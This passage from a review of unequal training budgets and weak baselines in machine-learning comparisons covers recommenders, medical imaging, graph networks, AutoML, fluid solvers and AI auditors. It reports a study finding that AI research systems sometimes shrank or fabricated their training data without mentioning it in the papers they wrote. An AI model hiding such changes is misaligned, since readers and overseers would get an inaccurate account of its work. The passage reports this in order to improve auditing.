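| KGRec, faulty graph of direct links | 3 of 3 | 8.45 | 11.07 |
| KGRec, corrected graph of direct links | 2 of 3 | 14.57 | 14.81 |
| KGRec, corrected graph of publishers | 3 of 3 | 12.04 | 13.79 |
| LightGCL | 1 of 3 | 14.01 | 14.00 |

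The gains range from nothing to 31%, so hitting the limit doesn't show how much a method has lost. One DSL run hit the limit but had already peaked at epoch 96, and it stopped by itself at epoch 111.

### Two budgets from one run

Podstawski got the results for both limits from a single run. When epoch 100 ends, code he added tests the checkpoint with the best validation score so far and saves the result as the score for the 100-epoch limit. Training then continues until early stopping or epoch 500, and the best checkpoint of the whole run gives the score for the 500-epoch limit. If early stopping ends the run before epoch 100, the two scores are the same.

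Continuing a baseline's 100-epoch run, instead of starting a new one, avoids computing the first 100 epochs again. More importantly, both scores then come from the same random start and the same order of examples, so their difference reflects only the extra epochs. Separate runs would add noise even with the same seed, because some calculations on graphics processors don't come out exactly the same each time. When Podstawski repeated one method, HCCF, with identical settings and the same seed, its scores ranged from 12.11 to 12.75, a spread as large as LightGCN's whole gain from longer training.

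The score saved at epoch 100 of a longer run can replace the score from a separate 100-epoch run only if training is identical up to that point. This holds if the learning rate is constant or falls by a fixed factor per epoch. If the schedule stretches to fit the planned length, the long run's learning rate is still high at epoch 100, so the saved score would be too low and the gain from training longer would look too large. Other settings tied to the planned length, such as a warm-up defined as a percentage of the run, also make the two runs differ. Podstawski describes each run's learning rate as a single value, so the condition probably holds in his audit, but researchers who use the method with cosine schedules would need separate runs.

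### What the longer limit changed

The longer limit changed two of Podstawski's conclusions, one of which concerned how much the faulty graphs lowered scores. With the graph of direct links, correcting the error raised KGRec's score by 6.13 points under the 100-epoch limit but by only 3.74 under the 500-epoch limit. KGRec learned more slowly from the faulty graph, so the short limit lowered its score more there and made the error look about 60% more harmful. The shrinking of this gap depended on the network's depth. When he fixed the depth at two layers, the gap widened with longer training for two of the three seeds. KGRec scored higher with the corrected graph every time.

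The gap between two methods that use knowledge graphs narrowed under the longer training limit. With the corrected graph of publishers, KGRec trailed KGIN by 2.7 points under the short limit and by 1.0 under the long one.

Few rankings changed. Of the 36 pairs of results that Podstawski compared under both limits, 28 kept their order, one swapped with all three seeds, and seven swapped with some seeds but not others. By contrast, correcting the graphs reversed ten of 27 comparisons. EASE, a simple linear model that takes about four minutes to fit on an ordinary processor, scored 16.84 and beat every neural method at either limit.

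Only the training limit changed in this comparison, so the gains of at most 31% can be attributed to longer training. Other faults had larger effects. Correcting the graphs raised scores by up to 73% under the original limit. KGIN had scored almost zero in the original benchmark because of a bug in a third-party copy of its code, but it scored 11.7 on the same faulty graph with its inventors' code.

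The best learning rate for KGCL, the best knowledge-graph method, also depended on training length. Podstawski tried rates ten times higher and ten times lower than the default. The default had the best validation score under the 100-epoch limit, but the lower rate did best under the 500-epoch limit and raised the test score from 16.04 to 16.19. The original benchmark couldn't have found this, because a bug made its tuning program ignore the listed learning rates and run the default every time.

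### Larger baselines in medical imaging

In medical imaging, segmentation means labelling every point of a scan, for example as kidney, tumour or neither. Since 2018 a common baseline has been nnU-Net, a program that automatically configures an established kind of network, the U-Net, for each new dataset. Many later papers claimed to beat it with newer designs. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, tested 19 networks and variants on six datasets. They allowed each the same graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, and built larger versions of nnU-Net that use more of that memory, so that heavy new networks would face baselines of similar weight. These are some of the scores for overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect:

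| Network | Training time | Kidneys and tumours | Abdominal organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | 9 h | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| nnU-Net, medium | 12 h | 86.8 | 88.8 |
| nnU-Net, large | 35 h | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| nnU-Net, extra large | 66 h | 88.7 | 89.7 |
| MedNeXt | 68 h | 88.3 | 89.6 |
| U-Mamba | 24 h | 86.2 | 89.1 |
| U-Mamba without its Mamba layers | 24 h | 86.0 | 89.0 |
| CoTr, a transformer hybrid | 18 h | 84.6 | 88.0 |

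MedNeXt scores 2.2 points higher than the original nnU-Net on kidneys and tumours, but it takes more than seven times as long to train. It scores 0.4 points lower than the nnU-Net version that trains for about as long. On three other datasets, MedNeXt scores 0.9 to 1.4 points higher than that version, partly because the two programs resample scans differently. Resampling a set of heart scans to a uniform resolution raised the large nnU-Net's score from 91.69 to 92.64, about the same as MedNeXt's 92.65.

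Isensee and colleagues also switched off the Mamba layers that were meant to improve U-Mamba, and the scores barely changed. The original gain had come from using a stronger U-Net than the baseline's. On five of the six datasets, no transformer-based network matched the original nnU-Net, although two beat it on the heart scans.

The study provides little evidence about training length itself. The larger baselines take longer mainly because each step processes larger parts of a scan with a bigger network, and Isensee and colleagues don't give epoch counts for the main comparison. They raised the number of epochs only for a rival framework, Auto3DSeg, on one split of the kidney data. Its default run scored 83.7 after 40 hours on one processor. With three times as many epochs, eight processors, finer resolution and larger sections of each scan, it scored 87.8 after 247 processor-hours. That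 was better than the original nnU-Net (86.3 in 9 hours) but slightly worse than the medium version (87.9 in 11 hours). Too much changed at once to tell how much of the four-point rise came from the extra epochs.

Isensee also invented nnU-Net, and his co-author Saikat Roy is the first author of the MedNeXt paper. Most of the networks ran inside the nnU-Net framework, which might have suited some better than others. But the control on U-Mamba doesn't depend on who made the framework, since both versions ran in the same one.

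### Graph networks and the last layer

A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer of the older graph networks, called message-passing networks, points exchange information only with their neighbours. In graph transformers, every point can attend to every other, which should help when distant points affect each other. In *Long Range Graph Benchmark*, Dwivedi, Rampášek and colleagues (2022) introduced five datasets to test this and found that transformers did much better than the older networks on most of them. Later papers on transformers often copied the older networks' scores.

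Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023), in *Where Did the Gap Go?*, reran three older networks (GCN, GINE and GatedGCN) and a transformer called GPS. They varied one setting at a time, trying about a dozen configurations per method and dataset, kept every network within the benchmark's limit of 500,000 weights, and trained the final versions with four seeds. The table gives the published score and then the new one. Higher scores are better except on peptide structure, where the score measures error.

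| Method | Peptide function | Peptide structure (error) | Labelling image regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.3 → 68.6 | 0.350 → 0.246 | 12.7 → 20.8 |
| GINE | 55.0 → 66.2 | 0.355 → 0.247 | 12.7 → 27.2 |
| GatedGCN | 60.7 → 67.7 | 0.336 → 0.248 | 28.7 → 38.8 |
| GPS (transformer) | 65.4 → 65.3 | 0.250 → 0.251 | 37.5 → 44.4 |

On both peptide tasks, the ranking reverses, and all three older networks beat GPS, the transformer. On image regions, every method improves and GPS keeps its lead. On a second, larger image dataset, the gap between GPS and GatedGCN grows from 7.7 points to 9.6.

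Tönshoff and colleagues traced most of these gains to settings unrelated to training length. On the peptide tasks, the key change was to the last part of the network, which produces the prediction. Dwivedi and colleagues had used a single linear layer there. Replacing it with a two-layer version and changing nothing else closed almost the whole gap on peptide structure. On the image task, the raw inputs had very different scales, and nearly all earlier work had left them unadjusted. Rescaling them accounted for at least half of the gain for GCN, GINE and GPS.

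All four methods in the new comparison ran for 250 epochs on the peptide tasks and 200 on the image ones. But Tönshoff and colleagues didn't vary the length, and they also switched to a cosine schedule, so the study can't show whether longer training contributed anything. In the original benchmark, Dwivedi and colleagues had limited every run to 60 hours and judged this enough for every model except SAN, a transformer, on the larger image dataset. SAN needed about 2,190 seconds per epoch there, so 60 hours allowed roughly 99 epochs, while GCN could have completed more than 1,900. The clearest case of undertraining in that benchmark therefore hurt one of the newer methods.

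A fifth task, predicting which distant atoms in a molecule touch in three dimensions, had a scoring problem. The program ranks an atom's true partner against other candidates. The benchmark's code left other correct partners among the candidates, although the paper described removing them. Removing them raised scores by about 2 points without retraining, and removing the impossible pairing of an atom with itself added 9 to 10 more. GPS was level with the older networks until that last step, which put it slightly ahead.

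The current version of Dwivedi and colleagues' paper refers readers to this reassessment for the baselines. Tönshoff and colleagues suggested that their results on the peptide and molecule tasks arose either because programs can solve these tasks without information from distant points, or because transformers are no better at using it. Higher scores for one kind of network can't show which explanation is right, so Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025) proposed a mathematical measure of how far apart the interacting points are in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*. They used it to examine how long-range the common benchmark tasks are.

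## Detecting the confound from published papers and estimating how common it is

Retraining a baseline is the surest way to find out whether it was undertrained, but one such run took Petrov and Macdonald 21 hours, and most readers don't rerun experiments. They can still check a paper for signs that the new method had a larger training budget. Researchers have also surveyed hundreds of papers for weak baselines, which gives a rough idea of how often comparisons go wrong, although short training is only one cause.

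### Signs in the paper, the code and the logs

| Sign | Where to look | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The new method has more epochs or steps than the baseline | Appendix, configuration files | One method does less work per step |
| The baseline's best epoch is at or near the cap | Appendix, training logs | A learning rate that falls to zero |
| The baseline's learning curve is still rising at the end | Plots of score against epoch | A learning rate that falls to zero |
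| The baseline scores lower than in other papers | Older papers, leaderboards | A different data split, measure or network size |
| The new method takes longer than its stated time budget | Timing tables, logs | A slower or busier machine |

The most direct sign of the confound is a mismatch in epoch counts, like the one GATD's reviewers objected to. If a paper gives only the new method's epochs and says that all baselines use their official settings, the reader has to look up each baseline's epochs in its original paper. A configuration file may list steps instead of epochs. With 50,000 training images in batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps, so 117,300 steps for the new method and 39,100 for the baseline mean 300 epochs against 100.

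A run can differ from its configuration file, as it did in HuggingBench, where the tuning program ignored the listed learning rates. Training logs are better evidence of how a model was trained, if the authors release them.

A best epoch close to the maximum number of epochs, or a learning curve that is still rising at the end, suggests that the run ended too soon. Neither sign is reliable if the learning rate decays to zero, because the score often climbs as the learning rate shrinks.

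A reader can use a baseline's scores from two complete runs of different lengths to estimate roughly how much of a new method's lead would remain with equal training. Suppose the baseline's original paper reports 75.0% accuracy after 50 epochs and 76.0% after 100, a gain of one point from doubling the training. Going from 100 to 300 epochs is log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, so at the same rate the baseline would reach about 77.6%. If the new method scored 78.4% after 300 epochs, about 0.8 points of its 2.4-point lead over the 100-epoch baseline would remain. Learning curves usually flatten eventually, so this estimate is more likely to understate the new method's advantage than to overstate it.

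A baseline that scores far below its results elsewhere, like BERT4Rec in the DuoRec paper, is suspicious even if the paper gives no training details. But short training isn't the only possible cause, since a bad learning rate or a mistake in the data can produce the same low score.

### A 60-second budget that took 120 seconds

AutoML programs automatically choose and train a model for a table of data. Developers often compare them with a fixed time budget per dataset, but they don't always check how long each program actually ran. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) re-examined one of their own comparisons of this kind. Their program, Orcetra, tries many standard models one after another and keeps the best. They compared it with two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public datasets, with a budget of 60 seconds per dataset. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of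 the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, with ties on the rest.

Orcetra checked the clock before starting each new model but never interrupted one in training. Its median time per dataset was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon, and it took more than twice its budget on half of the datasets. Zhang and Zhao also ran four datasets at once on a single machine. When the processors were busy, FLAML and AutoGluon kept roughly to the time limit by trying fewer models, while Orcetra ran for longer, which readers could not tell from a table of scores.

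The time budget here covers all the models a program tries, so it combines a training budget with a tuning budget. Orcetra had a second unfair advantage because it scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the best result, whereas its rivals chose their models on training data and used the test data once.

Zhang and Zhao reran a random sample of the datasets with both faults corrected. Orcetra now chose its model on validation data, a separate program could stop it if it ran too long, and all three programs had the same number of processor cores. The table shows the percentage of datasets that each program won.

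| Comparison | Datasets | Orcetra | AutoGluon | FLAML | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 513 | 57.1 | 21.6 | 10.9 | 10.3 |
| Original run, where Orcetra took no longer than either rival | 63 | 44.4 | 27.0 | 20.6 | 7.9 |
| Original run, datasets in the later sample | 143 | 59.4 | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Corrected run | 143 | 34.3 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 10.5 |

In the corrected run, Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62, and it beat AutoGluon on 68 and lost on 62. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The check in the second row of the table needs no new runs, but it is biased because the datasets on which Orcetra finished quickly are probably the easy ones.

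To separate the two faults, Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches with the model chosen on test data and with it chosen on validation data. Orcetra won on 37.5% of the 104 datasets in the first case and 32.7% in the second, so choosing on test data added 4.8 points to its win rate. They attribute most of the remaining fall in the win rate to unequal computing.

That attribution is plausible, but they reached it by elimination, and one of their results fits it badly. In an earlier comparison with FLAML alone, they ran one dataset at a time with a 30-second budget. Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets, although the median times were almost equal, at 30.0 seconds for Orcetra and 31.3 for FLAML. Unequal time can't explain much of that lead, and a peeking effect of about five points seems too small to explain the rest. The 4.8 points may be an underestimate, because the peeking score in the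 rerun left out most of the standard models that Orcetra tries first. Zhang and Zhao didn't repeat the 30-second comparison under the corrected rules. Two of the paper's figures are also placeholders marked as waiting for the corrected run, so the final percentages may change a little.

A busy machine can produce a false gain even when the new method doesn't change. Zhang and Zhao added a step to Orcetra that combines several models, then reran the comparison on the 131 regression datasets. Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, although it never chose a combined model and its scores were identical on 117 datasets. The machine was busier during the second run, so AutoGluon and FLAML tried fewer models and often scored worse.

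Zhang and Zhao recommend a column in the results table with the time each method really took. If the median times differ by more than a few per cent, the methods had different amounts of computing. They also suggest reporting how many candidates each search tried, because a reader can then judge how much luck could be in the best score. For K candidates with accuracy p on m test examples, the best score is too high by at most about

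√(p(1 − p)/m) × √(2 ln K).

With an accuracy of 74.9%, 6,000 test examples and 40 candidates, the formula gives a bias of about 1.5 percentage points. Orcetra's median lead over the better of its two rivals was only 0.10 points on the classification datasets. The formula overstates the bias, however, because all the candidates face the same test examples and an easy set helps them all. The measured bias averaged 0.27 points with 80 candidates and was 0.11 points with two, so peeking tends to help a method more when it has a larger budget.

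### How well AI models spot flawed comparisons

Reviewers can also ask an AI model to look for unfair comparisons. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge experimental designs. A language model wrote descriptions, typically about 1,050 words long, of experiments from 981 papers that three leading conferences had selected as talks or highlights. It then made a copy of each description with one planted flaw, usually changing only about 2% of the text. The models being tested had to pick the sounder design in each of the resulting 1,858 pairs.

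Each model saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Of the two Anthropic models, Opus 5 scored 77.9%, while Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's models wrote the flawed designs.

These scores are hard to convert into a success rate for real papers. Ebadian and colleagues removed many pairs that the models found easy, which lowers the scores. They also had people with graduate training in machine learning check a sample of the pairs, and estimate from the answers that 86% of the planted flaws are real and matter. So even a perfect judge probably wouldn't score 100%. In most of the rejected pairs, the checkers agreed that the design had changed but weren't convinced that it was worse. Mismatched training lengths could easily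 cause the same disagreement, because some researchers think it's fair to run a baseline at its published settings.

In 20.5% of the pairs, the planted flaw is a confounded comparison, in which something else changes along with the method. A training-budget confound would belong in this category, or in a neighbouring one for comparisons that favour one method, for instance by tuning it more. The 20.5% is a share of the flaws that a language model planted and that survived the filtering, so it does not estimate how often published papers contain such flaws.

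None of the examples printed in the paper changes the length of training, and none of the categories is specific to it. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often a model would detect that a method trained for 300 epochs was compared with a baseline trained for 100. Ebadian and colleagues have released some of the pairs, so other researchers could count the ones that involve training length.

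The models' mistakes suggest that they might often miss the confound. When models chose the flawed design, they sometimes treated common practice as proof that a method was sound, and one preferred a flawed design because it followed the usual practice in its field. Running each baseline at its published configuration is also common practice, so a model with this habit would probably accept it. Models also gave credit for detail and openness, so they might rate a paper more favorably for openly listing 300 epochs for one method and 100 for another, when they should object to the mismatch.

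Judging a single design is harder than comparing two. Ebadian and colleagues had models rate each design from 0 to 100 without seeing its partner, then checked whether the original was rated higher. Opus 5 got 68.8% of pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. Rating designs one at a time is closer to a reviewer's situation, because a reviewer has no corrected version of the paper for comparison.

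On 896 difficult pairs, two models did better when told that one of the designs contained a flaw, and better still when also told the type of flaw. A reviewer will therefore probably learn more by asking a model to list the epochs, steps and schedule of every method than by asking whether the experiments are sound.

### What logs and code add to an audit

AI scientist systems plan experiments, run them and write the paper, so a reviewer may have no human author to ask about the training runs. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for choosing convenient test datasets, letting test data into training, misusing metrics, and picking results that looked good on the test data.

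They then tested how well an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which contained it. They first gave the auditor only the finished paper, and then the paper with the experiment logs and code.

| What the auditor saw | Correct verdicts | Flawed projects it caught | Sound projects it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
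| Paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding logs and code helped most in detecting test data in the training set, raising accuracy from 45.5% to 80.0%. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because natural examples of some faults were rare, so Luo and colleagues planted those faults in the code and changed the logs to match.

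Even the better auditor would raise many false alarms if most papers were sound. Suppose that 100 papers in 1,000 contain a given fault. Given logs and code, the auditor would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag about 270 of the 900 papers without the fault. Only about 22% of its warnings would be correct, so a person would still have to check each one.

Training length was not one of the four faults. It should be easier to audit than most of them, because a log usually shows how many steps each model took, and a program can compare the step counts without judging anyone's intentions. This is a guess that the study did not test.

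The experiments also showed that AI research systems sometimes change the training data without reporting it, which can mislead readers about training budgets. In 20 runs of the test for leaked data, Agent Laboratory once used only part of the supplied dataset and once made up a synthetic one. According to its logs, it did this to speed up training or prototyping, but neither paper mentioned the change. The AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the data in five of its 20 runs, and its papers sometimes left this out. If a system trains on a fifth of the data without reporting it, 100 epochs take a fifth of the steps that a reader would calculate from the paper. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require full logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

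### Better scores elsewhere for the same baseline

A reader can compare a baseline's score with those in a few other papers, and a program can do this for a whole field. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to collect 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers on graph learning. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a score another paper had already published for the same method on the same dataset. Ritzert also worked on the earlier reassessment in which Tönshoff and colleagues reran older graph networks.

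The figure sounds worse than it is, because a paper with many results has many chances to fail. Even if two methods are equally good, a result will wrongly test as worse about 2.5% of the time in a standard test at the 5% level. The collection contains about 31 results per paper, and if those were independent, 54% of papers would have at least one false alarm. The true share is hard to calculate. It is lowered by the many results that have no earlier score to compare with, but raised by Ritzert's choice to compare each result with the best earlier score, which may have been lucky. He also didn't correct for the number of tests, and he counted any difference as significant if neither paper gave a standard deviation.

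Other figures in the study are harder to attribute to chance. On the Actor dataset, 29.6% of the individual results were worse than a score in another paper. Ritzert also found that in 38.5% of cases, replacing the reported score with the best published one would have moved the method at least halfway to the top score on that dataset. Some of these gaps may come from slight differences in test procedures between papers, which the program can't always detect.

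Weak baselines were less common on a group of datasets with its own leaderboard, where authors can easily look up the best scores. This suggests that some authors don't know that a better score exists.

The study doesn't record why a baseline was weak, and in at least one prominent case training length was probably not the main reason. About 37% of the tables for the benchmark's peptide-structure task contained an outdated baseline score. Tönshoff and colleagues had closed nearly all of the gap on that task by changing the older networks' last layer.

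### Weak solvers in research on fluids

Weak baselines also appear in fields where the baseline needs no training. Engineers predict the flow of air and water with partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and speed change in space and time. Numerical solvers, programs that calculate approximate solutions to these equations step by step, have existed for decades. Many researchers now train neural networks to produce the solutions faster.

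McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for papers that compared the speed of the two approaches on equations related to fluids. They found 82, and in 76 of these the authors claimed that machine learning beat a standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim checked each of the 76 against two rules:

- The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time. A solver can run much faster if the user accepts a rougher answer, so a rough neural network has to face an equally rough solver.
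- The solver must be an efficient one for the equation in question.

They judged that 60 of the 76 papers, or 79%, used a weak baseline. Two more were doubtful and 14 had a strong baseline. According to the verdicts on individual papers, 41 broke the first rule and 25 broke the second, including 6 that broke both. The first rule resembles a matched-budget control, because both are meant to stop one method from getting more computation than the other. But a numerical solver has no epochs, so none of the 60 cases is a training-budget confound.

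The review depends on the judgement of two experts, although they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They also tested some of their verdicts by rerunning ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, which beat the neural network in seven. These ten are not a random sample, because the experts mostly chose highly cited papers on simpler problems.

McGreivy and Hakim also noticed that papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements. A very large gain is therefore a reason to check the baseline more carefully. They add that speed comparisons usually leave out the computing needed to create the training data and train the network.

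### Comparisons that leave out the amount of computing

Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, came closest to checking training budgets. He reviewed 186 papers on whether general language models can replace specialised models for data such as tables, graphs and time series, then examined the 12 comparisons that mattered most to his conclusions. Only four of them reported or controlled the amount of computing.

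The reported budgets may not be equal, so fewer than four of the comparisons may have matched budgets. It is also unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. Rezaee chose the 12 because they were important to his argument, and he did the review's screening by himself. Even if the 12 were a random sample, 4 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share from about 14% to 61%.

One study in his review shows how much an unreported difference can hide. Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The smaller systems were at least as accurate and took up to a thousand times less time to train and use.

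### Baselines that an AI agent builds

Surveys of published scores can't show how well a baseline would have done with more work. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build new baselines for 36 prediction tasks, which they chose from papers on new deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task, Opus 5 wrote a program that trained a model from scratch. The program had to run in at most 30 minutes without a graphics processor.

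They measured success as

(agent's score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score),

where the trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the average. For example, if the trivial rule scores 50, the published method 90 and the agent's model 88, the agent has recovered 38 of the 40 points, or 95%.

The median across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the mean was 85.7%. The agent's model matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks and recovered less than half of the gap on six. Ellington and colleagues left the roughly 13% of attempts that produced no usable predictions out of the main figures. Counting them as zero would lower the mean to 79.6%. For most tasks, the agent could read the published score before it started, which may have helped it decide when to stop.

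The study compared the agent's models with published scores and did not rerun the original methods with the same amount of computing. The difference in budgets probably favoured the published methods, which makes the 12 matches more striking. The study tests whether a simpler kind of model would have been enough, not whether the baselines in the original papers were undertrained.

In a smaller experiment with nine tasks, raising the time limit for a single program from 30 to 150 minutes left the mean at 0.88. Letting the agent improve its program repeatedly for five hours raised the mean to 0.96. The agent probably gained more from trying different models than from training one for longer, although the difference was not statistically significant. The agent also had access to more published scores in the longer runs.

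### Counting unequal epochs directly

None of these surveys counts how often a new method trained for more epochs than its baselines. They measure weak baselines from any cause, including poor tuning, outdated scores, badly chosen solvers and setup mistakes. We can't work out the share due to short training from earlier replications either, because it varies widely, even between datasets for the same BERT4Rec code.

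A direct count would record the training length of the new method and of every baseline in a random sample of papers. Suppose that in a sample of 200 papers, the new method trained for longer in 80, the lengths were equal in 60, and the other 60 didn't report enough information to compare them. The share of papers with a longer-trained new method would then be between 40% and 70%, before allowing for sampling error of about 7 points either way.

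Language models could do much of the reading. Ritzert's program processed about 20 papers an hour, and in a test on one large table, every number that the models copied was correct. But he needed a more capable model to find how many times researchers had repeated each experiment. Epoch counts are likely to be at least as hard to find, because they may appear in an appendix, in the code or only in the baseline's original paper.

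To estimate how many gains depend on mismatched budgets, researchers would also have to rerun the comparisons from a random subset of the 80 mismatched papers with equal budgets. Training each new method only as long as its baselines would take the least compute. If the gains disappeared in 12 of 30 papers, the estimate would be 40%, plus or minus about 18 percentage points. That is imprecise, but it would avoid the selection problem in the controls that authors publish about their own methods.
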